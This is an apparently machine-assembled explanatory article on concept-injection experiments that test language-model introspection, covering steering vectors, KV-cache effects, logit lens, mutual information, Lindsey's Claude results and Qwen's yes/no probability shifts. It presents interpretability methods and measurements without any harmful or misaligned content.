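# Measuring what a language model knows about an injected concept: output probabilities, mutual information and free-text answers

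## How a concept is injected and how the model's answer can be read

Concept injection is a way to study what a large language model can report about its own internal state. A researcher finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as "bread", and adds it to the model's activity while the model processes an unrelated text. The researcher then asks the model whether it notices anything and, if so, what. Because the researcher chose the concept, they can check the reply against a known right answer, which they can't do in an ordinary conversation with a model about its "thoughts".

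Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced concept injection, tested it on Anthropic's Claude models and judged their written replies. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran a version of it on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a smaller, open-weight model. Qwen answered "no" by default, but the probability it gave to "yes" changed slightly with the injection. Whether Qwen noticed anything therefore depends on whether its answer is taken to be the word it wrote or the probability it gave to "yes".

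### Tokens, layers and the stored past

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. OLMo 3 32B, an open model used in one of the experiments below, has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Whatever enters the sum stays there unless a later layer removes it. A researcher can therefore inject a concept by adding a vector to the stream, which later layers read as part of the sum.

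Information moves between tokens through attention. The model computes a key and a value from each token's residual stream. For a later token, it computes a query, compares it with the keys of earlier tokens, and passes the later token a mixture of their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The keys and values of past tokens never change, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

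The cache preserves traces of earlier internal states as well as of earlier text. If a researcher alters the model's activations during the first message and then stops, the stored keys and values of that message remain altered, and the injection can affect later tokens only through them. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) checked this on OLMo in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. When they blocked attention from the altered tokens to the rest of the text, the disturbance disappeared completely from later positions.

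### Making a steering vector and adding it

The pattern that stands for a concept is a steering vector. The simplest recipe is a subtraction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, take two prompts, for example one expressing love and one expressing hate, and subtract the activations of one from those of the other at a chosen layer. A single pair also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the concept, and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses a mean difference over contrasting prompts instead. Lindsey's version compares one word with many others:

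v(bread) = h("Tell me about bread.") − average of h("Tell me about w.") over other words w

Here h is the activation at the token just before the model's reply begins. The request and the chat format are the same in every prompt, so they cancel, leaving what is specific to "bread".

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA) instead. They pair "Please talk about cats." with "Please talk about anything." and follow both with the same short opening of a reply, repeating this with many different openings. They then centre each pair of activations, which leaves two points on opposite sides of zero, and find the direction along which the points from all pairs spread out most. If the pairs differ mainly in the concept, this direction lies close to the mean difference. But the two methods can disagree, because PCA in effect squares the differences, so a few pairs with very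 large differences can shift the direction. PCA also gives the direction no natural length or sign.

Injection itself is one addition:

h becomes h + αv

The number α is the injection strength, and published values are hard to compare. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use 20 for the 32B Qwen model and 2.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, while most of Lindsey's examples use 2. Even within one model, the same α can produce injections of different sizes at different layers. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that the raw concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41.

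Rubin and colleagues deal with this by scaling v to length 1 and multiplying it by r, the median length of the model's own activations at that layer. The rule becomes h + αrv, so a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation. For example, they convert an earlier result that used a coefficient of 5 on a unit-length vector. Whether 5 is large depends on the model. Activations at the layer in question had a median length of 2.464, so the injection was 5 / 2.464 ≈ 2.03 times as long as a typical activation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) instead scales each injection by the activation at the position it alters. Neither correction fully solves the problem, because vectors of equal relative length may still disrupt two networks to different degrees, as Rubin and colleagues warn.

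Experiments also differ in when they inject the concept. Lindsey starts the injection just before the question and keeps it on throughout the reply. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inject only while the model processes a first user message and a fixed, nearly empty reply, then remove the vector before they ask anything. The model therefore never writes text under steering from which it could guess the concept, and any effect has to come through the KV cache.

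### Logits, probabilities and the lean towards "yes"

At the top of the stack the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix called the unembedding. The result is one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores z into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j

Only differences between logits count: adding 10 to every score changes no probability. For a yes/no question the useful quantity is the yes/no logit difference,

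d = z(yes) − z(no) = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

and if the two words share practically all the probability between them, P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

In the Qwen experiment, described in the vgel.me blog post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.150% without an injection and 0.522% after an injection of "cat". The corresponding logit differences are ln(0.00150 / 0.99850) ≈ −6.50 and ln(0.00522 / 0.99478) ≈ −5.25. The injection raised the difference by 1.25, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 3.5.

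The same change in d can produce a small or large change in probability, depending on the starting point. Here P(yes) rises by 0.37 percentage points. Had the model started undecided, at d = 0, a push of 1.25 would have raised P(yes) from 50% to 78%. Shifts in percentage points under two prompts with different baselines are therefore not directly comparable. Probabilities are still useful because they give the frequency of the words a reader would see. When the model draws its next token at random according to these probabilities, "yes" turns up about once in 670 draws without the injection and once in 190 with it, so someone who reads a few dozen replies will probably see only "no". Temperature, a setting that rescales the logits before the draw, changes these odds.

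### The logit lens

Normally the unembedding acts only on the output of the last layer. The logit lens applies it to earlier ones. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain the step by writing the final logits in terms of the residual stream at some middle layer ℓ:

final logits = LayerNorm[h(ℓ) + everything later layers add] × W

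W is the unembedding and LayerNorm a standard rescaling. The logit lens sets the later additions to zero:

lens logits at layer ℓ = LayerNorm[h(ℓ)] × W

The result is the prediction the model would make if its computation stopped at layer ℓ. For the injection question, this gives a value of P(yes) at every layer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add up the probabilities of several spellings of "yes", plus the Chinese 是, because the most probable variant at a middle layer may differ from the one at the final layer.

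The logit lens has a known weakness. Training fits W to the last layer's output, and nothing forces earlier layers to use the same format. A layer could hold information in rotated coordinates that a later layer rotates back. The lens would then return nonsense at the earlier layer, even though the information was present. Belrose and colleagues call the gradual change of format representational drift. They found that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and that in BLOOM and OPT-125M its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a translation into the final format for each layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats the failure of the plain logit lens in early layers as well established.

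A flat P(yes) in the early layers is therefore weak evidence that the injection has left no trace there. A high P(yes) in a middle layer also needs careful interpretation, because later layers may overwrite it. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that this can happen to a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the logit lens correlational rather than causal. To learn whether the model uses the information the lens displays, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the output changes.

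### Entropy and mutual information

P(yes) measures detection. For identification, mutual information captures more than the share of trials on which the model picks the right concept, because it also reflects any regular pattern in how the model confuses concepts.

The starting point is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity X before anyone has looked at the evidence:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

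A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Nine equally likely concepts, the number in the test by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, have log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing Y, here the model's answer, lowers the uncertainty about X, here the concept. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, who used it to measure the grammatical information in a model's activations, write it as

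I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once Y is known.

In a two-concept example, an experimenter injects "bread" or "truth" with equal probability, so the entropy of the injected concept, H(X), is 1 bit. The model always answers "truth" when "truth" is injected, but when "bread" is injected it answers "bread" half the time and "truth" the other half.

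- The model answers "bread" on a quarter of all trials. The concept is then certainly "bread", and 0 bits of uncertainty remain.
- It answers "truth" on the other three quarters. In two thirds of those trials the concept was "truth" and in one third "bread", which leaves −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

The average remaining uncertainty is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 0.92 ≈ 0.69 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits.

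This model is right on 75% of trials. A model that was right 75% of the time on each concept separately would have the same accuracy but only 0.19 bits of mutual information, because none of its answers would identify the concept with certainty. A model that answered "truth" whenever "bread" was injected, and "bread" whenever "truth" was injected, would never be right but would score the full 1 bit. Mutual information measures how well somebody who has learned the pattern of the answers could work out the concept. Only the confusion matrix, the full table of injected against chosen concepts from which researchers compute mutual information, shows whether the model names the concept correctly.

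### What a sampled word leaves out

An injection affects the activations, the activations determine the logits, and the model draws a word from the logits. The draw depends on the concept only through the logits. For any chain like this the data-processing inequality holds: a later step cannot contain more information about the source than the step before it. In symbols,

I(concept; sampled word) ≤ I(concept; logits)

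The logits can carry far more information than a sampled word. If the experimenter injects "cat" into Qwen on half of the trials, with everything else fixed, the logit difference is either −6.50 or −5.25. Anyone who knows these two values can tell whether there was an injection, so the logits carry the full 1 bit. A single sampled word is nearly always "no" in both cases, so it carries only about 0.0008 bits by the formula above.

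The inequality compares a word with the logits behind that same word, so it doesn't show that reading probabilities always tells us more than reading text. A written reply contains many words, each with its own set of logits, and a reply that goes on to name "bread" may contain far more information about the concept than P(yes) at one position.

Information can be present without being usable. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decode them, but they are useless to a reader who cannot decode them. The paper therefore defines usable information relative to what a given reader can compute. Usable information can grow with processing, as it does when someone decodes a message. A signal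 that the logit lens picks up only in late layers is therefore consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the information was there earlier in a form that the lens could not read.

### Three readings, three questions

The experiments in the following sections read the model's answer in one of three ways.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues start the model's reply with "The answer is" and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token with and without an injection. This method can pick up very small shifts, but it measures only whether the model detects an injection. It also needs control questions, because an injection that made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question would produce the same shift.

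The researchers test identification with a prompt that lists nine concepts and the option "no injection" by number, then read the logits of the digits. This is easier than naming the concept because the prompt limits the answer to ten options, so a model that would never produce "fear" unprompted may still favour the right digit.

Free-text reports are the most demanding way to read the model's answer. Lindsey tells the model that a researcher may inject thoughts, asks whether it detects one and what it is about, and has another model grade the reply. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) count detection and correct naming separately. They also prefill the reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", which forces the model to name something even when it would have denied the injection. They consider naming less interesting than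 detection, because adding a "bread" direction in a late layer can be expected to make the model output the word "bread". Detection requires the model to respond to whether its internal state fits the context.

These readings involve three questions that are easy to confuse: whether an outsider can decode the injection from the activations, whether the model can use it to answer a question, and whether the model mentions it.

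Rubin and colleagues show that a change to a model's activations can be decoded even when the model's answers don't reflect it. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked which. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the activations just before the model answered. After 8.4 billion tokens, early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Decoding partly worked even in networks with random weights, where a probe at a later token reached 31.5% under the strongest injection, against 11.5% with no injection. A network that has learned nothing can hardly be said to know where the disturbance was, so a probe's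 success is weak evidence about what the model knows.

The comparison is limited because the probe learned from 288 labelled trials while the model saw no examples, and because the task was to identify where the injection was made, not what was injected. When Rubin and colleagues injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's own accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%, so a poor score at one layer does not show that the model cannot do the task.

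By default, Qwen uses the injected state without reporting it. The injection changes the odds of "yes", but the model's written reply is still "no". How much that change proves is debatable, even leaving aside the dispute over the word "introspection". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their readout of the concept could reflect an injected pattern that persists without the model recognising it. Lindsey is stricter and counts only what a model puts into words, but grants that a model could in principle introspect without its replies showing it.

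## Free-text reports of injected thoughts in Claude models

Lindsey's main test is a short, fixed conversation with Claude. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* prints the full prompt. The user introduces themselves as an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind. They say they will inject a thought about a specific word in half of the trials and use the other half as controls. The experimenter fills in Claude's first reply, "Ok." The user then announces trial 1 and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts at the line break before "Trial 1", so Claude reads the explanation without it.

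Lindsey has a reason for asking whether there is a thought before asking what it is. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites it to, and then produce "love" because the steering has made that word likely. The answer is true, yet the model need not have recognised anything before the word came out. To exclude such cases, Lindsey sets four conditions for a self-report:

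- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on that state and would change with it. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to is accurate but not grounded.
- Internality: the influence does not run through the model's earlier output. After three sentences about bread, a model could work out from its own text that something is steering it.
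- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it has the thought, instead of turning the thought straight into words.

Injection addresses grounding, because the experimenter sets the state and checks whether the reply changes accordingly. The yes/no question bears on the fourth condition, because a push towards the word "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes", so some further step has to turn the state into an answer. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and says that the paper does not demonstrate the fourth condition. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) grants that models detect injections accurately, but asks whether they represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity.

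### Settings and grading

The 50 concepts were randomly selected words, including dust, trumpets, sadness, secrecy, algorithms and bread. Lindsey subtracted the average for another 100 words from each concept's vector. He injected each vector at the layer it came from, so a layer may work well because it represents the concept clearly, because later layers can use the injected vector, or both.

For each model, Lindsey tried layers spaced throughout the network and strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials for each combination. The model wrote 100 tokens per trial at temperature 1. The published example replies come from temperature 0, at which the model always picks the most probable token.

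Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies, and a reply had to pass two tests to count as a success. The first was coherence. A reply failed if it was garbled, did not answer the question, brought in an invented scenario or denied that the model has thoughts. The second test required the reply to claim that there was an injected thought and then identify it correctly. Naming the concept together with the claim was acceptable, but a reply failed if it opened with the concept word or reported noticing the thought only after mentioning the concept.

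The grader was told to accept a closely related concept in place of the exact word. Its instructions listed "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the concept as a pass, although it doesn't contain the word "yes". They listed "Yes, I detect a" followed by the concept as a fail, on the grounds that this sounds like detecting a physical object. A different grader with different instructions could have scored the same replies somewhat differently.

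### What Claude reported

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials (roughly ten in 50), and Opus 4 performed similarly. Success peaked sharply at a layer about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, and injection strengths 2 and 4 were roughly tied for best. Lindsey saw no false positives from any production model (the versions Anthropic releases) in 100 control trials without an injection.

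Lindsey tested nine production models, going back to Claude 3 Haiku. Some models besides the two Opus 4 models also succeeded, at lower rates, but apart from those two, the results did not closely follow general capability. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Some of these often claimed injections that had not happened, although the variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 succeeded significantly more often than they gave false alarms. The base models, which had only been pretrained, had fairly high false positive rates, and none scored above zero overall.

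That overall score is the rate of correct identification minus the rate of false positives. A correct identification requires naming the right concept, but any claim of detection on a control trial counts as a false positive. For example, a base model might claim an injection on 60% of injected trials and 30% of controls, and name the right concept on 20% of injected trials. It would score 20 − 30 = −10 points, even though the injection doubled its rate of claims. A score at or below zero is therefore poor evidence that the injection has no effect on a model's answers.

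The kind of concept also mattered. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but had some success with famous people, countries, concrete nouns and verbs. Random vectors worked much less well. The model detected none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then only 9 in 100. At strength 4, concept vectors with their sign reversed worked about as well as the originals. Random and reversed vectors have no known meaning, so these trials can test only detection. The words the model gave, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", showed no pattern, and Lindsey suspects it made them up. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise found open models that often detected an injection but named the wrong concept.

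According to Anthropic's later paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude has a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that it can report when asked, and it is less able to report the rest of its processing. An injection might therefore be easier to report if it affects those patterns. This could explain the difference between vectors, but nobody has shown that it does.

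When the injection was weak, Claude typically said that it detected nothing. The signal may have been too faint, although Claude missed some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for it to detect others. When the injection was strong, the concept dominated its answers. With "dust", Claude claimed to see a speck of it, and with "vegetables", it answered as though it were a person, saying that fruit and vegetables were good for it. At still higher strengths, the text was often garbled.

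Some replies fell between these extremes, mentioning the concept without properly reporting it. After an injection of "ocean", Claude wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." After a late-layer injection of "amphitheaters", it denied noticing anything, wrote the word in the middle of a sentence, stopped, and then correctly reported an injected thought. The second reply fails the order rule because Claude could have inferred the injection from the word it had already written.

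### Six conditions behind one score

A reply therefore has to clear several hurdles to count. Let D stand for the model registering the injection internally, S for saying so, N for naming the right concept, O for doing this in the required order, C for staying coherent and G for satisfying the grader. If every success passes through all six, then

P(success) = P(D) × P(S | D) × P(N | D, S) × P(O | D, S, N) × P(C | D, S, N, O) × P(G | D, S, N, O, C)

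where the bar means "given". The following numbers are invented:

| Step, given all the steps before it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Registers the injection | 70% | 25% |
| Says so | 60% | 95% |
| Names the right concept | 65% | 95% |
| Keeps the required order | 85% | 97% |
| Stays coherent | 90% | 97% |
| Satisfies the grader | 95% | 95% |
| Success | 20% | 20% |

Models A and B both have a final score of 20%, so the score alone does not distinguish them. Model A registers nearly three times as many injections as model B, but most of these do not count toward its final score. Model B misses three quarters of the injections and reports almost all of the rest.

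A product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors, so under this formula a score of 20% means that each step succeeds at least 20% of the time. The score sets no upper limit on detection, and the lower limit holds only if every success began with detection. If steering pushed a model to say "yes" for a reason unrelated to detection, and then to say "bread", the reply would still pass the grader.

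A stronger injection should be easier for the model to register, but it also makes the model's answers less coherent. The strength with the best score may therefore not be the one at which the model registers the most injections.

Two of Lindsey's results give some idea of the step at which trials fail. Several older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and the variants trained to avoid refusals did better, which suggests that some trials fail because the model doesn't report what it detects. In the other result, Opus 4.1 was asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without any explanation of injection. Injecting a concept raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept. The model therefore responded to the injection fairly often but almost never met the full set of conditions.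 The 20% rate without injection also shows that the absence of false positives under the original prompt depends as much on that prompt as on the model.

Other methods, such as reading P(yes) in Qwen, are needed to measure how much signal is lost before it reaches the text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concludes that models are better able to detect injected thoughts than their default replies show.

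### Checks on the "yes"

To test whether steering makes Claude more agreeable in general, or less sure of its denials, Lindsey injected the same vectors while Opus 4.1 answered 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no". Half were factual ("Do most spiders have six legs?") and half were about the model ("Are you a human?"). Affirmative answers did not increase. The replies became incoherent at high strengths, but not at strength 2. This rules out a push toward "yes" large enough to change the written answers to those questions, but a smaller push, like the one in Qwen, could have occurred without changing them.

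Another possibility is that the injection makes Claude more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to bring bread up. To test this, Lindsey added "If not, tell me about a concept of your choice" to the question, so that Opus 4.1 could deny the injection and still discuss bread. Its detection rate was 18% in 50 trials, close to the original 20%. This also gives slightly more reason to trust the 20%, which comes from the best of many settings and so probably includes some luck.

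In the main test, the steering stays on while Claude writes. Two further experiments instead inject the concept only on the tokens of an earlier sentence. In one, Lindsey asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say which word it thought about while reading it. A grader matched that word to one of ten candidates, so chance was 10%. All the models Lindsey tested did well above chance at getting both answers right, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, so the injection had not simply overwritten the sentence. However, the Opus models did substantially worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

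In the other experiment, Lindsey prefilled Claude's answer with an unrelated word such as "bread" and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey had injected the concept "bread" before the prefilled word, Claude more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting after the prefilled word had no similar effect. The effect was strongest with injection at a layer a little over halfway through Opus 4.1, earlier than the best layer in the main test. Lindsey takes this difference as a sign that the two tests involve separate mechanisms.

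### What a written report adds

To measure P(yes), an experimenter has to decide in advance which tokens to compare and where in the reply to compare them, whereas a free-text reply can contain any words. When Lindsey injected a vector made from text in capital letters, Claude described it in terms of loudness and shouting, which an experimenter would probably not have listed in advance. Similarly, checking only the first "no" in the "ocean" and "amphitheaters" replies would have missed what came after it.

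Free text is also the only one of these measures available to most people. "Just ask the model what it's thinking about," Lindsey told VentureBeat, a technology news site, calling this "something anyone can do". Models would also have to use sentences to explain themselves to users. In the same interview, however, Lindsey warned against trusting models' accounts of their reasoning for now.

Most of the additional claims in a free-text report can't be checked. For example, Claude called the capital-letters thought "overly intense", and in other trials it described emotional reactions. Lindsey treats only the initial detection and basic identification of the concept as verified, and the rest as possible embellishment prompted by the question.

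### The limits Lindsey states

Lindsey used only one or a few prompts per experiment and expects the results to depend on the prompts, perhaps heavily. The concept vectors may have meanings for the model besides the intended word. The Claude models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of a difference in results. Injection is also an artificial situation that does not occur in training. Lindsey told VentureBeat that this puts the experiments "on hard mode", which would make 20% a pessimistic figure.

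The artificial setting can also count against the result. In the LessWrong discussion of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, one commenter compared the injection to a tap on the shoulder, which a person may feel while still being unaware of their own heartbeat. Lindsey partly concedes this, writing that it is unclear how the findings carry over to natural conditions and that the mechanisms could be shallow and narrow.

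Outside researchers can't run injection experiments on Claude, because these require access to the model's activations and Anthropic does not publish the weights. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the published set-ups on a wide range of models and found the overall picture "fairly messy", because other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection. Shiller argues that it is now up to researchers with access to the closed models to show that those models are different.

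## Yes/no probabilities in a model that answers "no"

With an open-weight model, anyone can run the injection and read the output probabilities. Theia Vogel did this in December 2025 with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer programming model, and described it in a post on vgel.me. After an injection of "cat", Qwen wrote "no", and Vogel checked how probable "yes" had been at that point. Vogel and three co-authors later extended the work from two concepts to nine, and from a handful of prompts to a full grid (Pearson-Vogel et al.). The latest of the paper's three versions dates from November 2026, and some results changed between versions.

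### Steer, store, remove, ask

Each measurement takes six steps:

1. The first user message resembles Lindsey's, with a researcher who injects "thoughts" on half of the trials. It ends by telling the model that this message and the next reply contain an injected concept.
2. The experimenter supplies the model's reply, which is just "{ }".
3. While Qwen processes these two messages, the program adds the steering vector at layers 21 to 42 with strength 20. The altered keys and values go into the KV cache.
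4. The program removes the vector.
5. A second user message asks whether Qwen detects an injected thought in its previous message, and tells it to begin with "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no".
6. The experimenter prefills "The answer is" and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

A parallel run repeats the steps without the vector. Both runs contain identical text, so any difference in P(yes) must come from the altered cache. The control trials mentioned in the prompt serve only to keep the model uncertain, and the experimenter doesn't need them.

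This setup keeps Qwen from guessing the concept from its own text, and it also rules out two other explanations. The experimenter reads a single probability, so Qwen can't reason in writing before it answers. The vector is also gone by the time Qwen computes that probability, so it can't directly make "yes" more likely.

The prompt states that injections occur on half of the trials and then, oddly, that one has taken place, even in the run without the vector. Qwen answers "no" in both runs, so its default answer contradicts the prompt, which implies "yes" each time.

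The design can't by itself exclude a general push towards "yes", which is why the experiment also needs control questions.

### The first numbers, in logits

With this short prompt, "bread" raised P(yes) from 0.150% to only 0.193%, while "cat" raised it to 0.522%. Vogel then added a long document to the first message. It argues that AI introspection is possible, explains how the KV cache carries earlier internal states forward, and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, P(yes) reached 53.1% for "cat" and 20.2% for "bread".

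Vogel tried two variations on the document with "cat" as the injected concept. In the first, which came from a debugging mistake, the prompt said that the concept lay only between the brackets of the "{ }" reply, although the injection covered both messages. The second replaced the document with lorem ipsum (meaningless filler text) of the same length.

The table converts these results to yes/no logit differences. The last two rows give the averages of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues over nine concepts.

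| Prompt | Concept | P(yes), no injection | P(yes), injection | Logit difference, no injection | Logit difference, injection | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | bread | 0.150% | 0.193% | −6.50 | −6.25 | +0.25 |
| No document | cat | 0.150% | 0.522% | −6.50 | −5.25 | +1.25 |
| Document | bread | 0.757% | 20.2% | −4.88 | −1.37 | +3.5 |
| Document | cat | 0.757% | 53.1% | −4.88 | +0.13 | +5.0 |
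| Document, wrong location | cat | 3.296% | 22.3% | −3.38 | −1.25 | +2.1 |
| Filler text | cat | 0.020% | 4.2% | −8.5 | −3.1 | +5.4 |
| No document | nine, averaged | 0.2% | 0.3% | −6.2 | −5.8 | +0.4 |
| Document | nine, averaged | 0.8% | 39.9% | −4.8 | −0.4 | +4.4 |

The averaged rows are approximate because the logit of an average probability differs from the average of the logits. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since a rise from "0.2%" to "0.3%" could reflect a logit shift of anywhere from almost zero to 0.8.

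With filler text, P(yes) was only 4.2%, which Vogel took as a sign that the document's content caused much of the effect. In logits, however, injecting "cat" moved the model at least as far with filler (5.4) as with the document (5.0). The final probabilities differ because filler lowered the starting point by 2 logits, while the document raised it by 1.6. For this concept, the extra length seems to explain the larger shift, while the document's argument seems to explain the more favourable starting point. Vogel suggests that length might help because a longer first message gives the program more tokens over which to inject the concept. In their summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues say that filler gave a much smaller shift than the document on average, but they give no logit figure for it.

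The evidence from the wrong-location prompt holds up better after conversion. With the same injection, the shift fell from 5.0 to 2.1 when the prompt gave a false location. If the altered cache merely made "yes" more likely, it is hard to see why a false location would more than halve the effect. However, this result comes from one concept and one accidental change of wording, and Qwen's answers vary a lot with wording.

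The smallest result, for "bread" without a document, is close to the limit of numerical precision. In Vogel's table, P(no) falls by 0.391 percentage points for both concepts, although P(yes) rises by 0.372 points for "cat" and only 0.043 for "bread". This is probably because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues loaded their models in bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three significant digits. The largest number below 1 in this format is 255/256, or 99.609%, which is 0.391 points below 100%. The logit differences in Vogel's table are also multiples of 0.125. Without an injection, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.150% in the main runs and 0.170% in a later set with the same short prompt, a difference of one 0.125 step. Injecting "bread" moved the logit difference by two steps, and injecting "cat" moved it by ten.

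The choice of layers affects the result more than rounding does. Vogel chose layers 21 to 42 as roughly the middle of the network, then tried all possible ranges to see which one raised P(yes) most for "cat". Layers 18 to 33 were close to the best. With the document, P(yes) rose to 89.5% for "cat" and 73.0% for "bread", which was not used in the search. But injecting at these layers no longer made Qwen talk about cats or bread when Vogel asked what it was thinking about. Apparently, injection raises P(yes) most at different layers from those where it most changes the topic, and Vogel had no firm explanation for this.

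The averages over nine concepts also contain a selection effect. vgel and colleagues say they picked the nine from a longer list, partly by how well the model detected them, so a random set would probably give a smaller average than 39.9%.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A model that nearly always writes "no" may be unable to tell injected trials from normal ones, or it may be able to tell them apart but need far more evidence than it has before it writes "yes". Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities.

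The theory assumes that each trial gives the observer some amount of evidence, which varies randomly from trial to trial. The observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence on trials with a signal and on trials without one, in units of the spread. The threshold, or criterion c, is the point at which the answer changes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas for estimating both from yes/no answers:

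d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of signal trials on which the observer says "yes", FA is the share on trials without a signal, and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to say "yes".

Dong and colleagues show why accuracy can't replace these two numbers. On a test of whether a model should call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 65% and 64%. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The models were about equally good at distinguishing the two kinds of example but had different thresholds for calling the tool.

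Without the document, Qwen's average P(yes) gives an H of 0.3% and an FA of 0.2%, so d′ is about 0.13 and c is 2.8. With the document, d′ is about 2.2 and c is 1.3. By this measure, the document helps Qwen's answers distinguish the trials and reduces the evidence needed for a "yes".

The threshold that remains still greatly lowers P(yes) on injected trials. Suppose someone added 2.6 to the yes/no logit difference on every trial with the document, injected or not. The average would rise from −4.8 to −2.2 without an injection and from −0.4 to +2.2 with one. P(yes) would then be about 10% without an injection and 90% with one, instead of 0.8% and 39.9%. Only the threshold would have changed, since the injection would shift the logits by the same amount as before.

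Without the document, the same correction achieves little. With the logit differences centred on zero, a shift of 0.4 gives 55% "yes" with an injection and 45% without. Drawing a word at temperature 1 is mathematically the same as adding random noise to the logit difference and writing "yes" if the result is above zero. This noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a shift of 0.4 has little effect on the answer.

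Reading the logits directly avoids this noise, but a small shift is then good evidence only if the difference varies little for other reasons. If the difference varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.1, a shift of 0.4 would give a d′ of 4, and an outsider with a well-placed threshold would classify about 98% of trials correctly, even though Qwen would write "no" on nearly all of them. If the standard deviation were 1, d′ would be 0.4 and the same outsider would be right about 58% of the time.

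The baseline varies a great deal between prompts but hardly at all for a single fixed prompt, where even a small shift stands out. In Vogel's runs without an injection, the logit difference ranged from −8.5 with filler to −3.4 with the wrong location. Injecting "cat" without the document gave −5.25, which is lower than the −4.88 from the document with no injection. Someone who applied one threshold to both prompts would call the wrong run injected. The shift is visible only in comparison with a matching run without the injection, which the experimenter has but the model doesn't.

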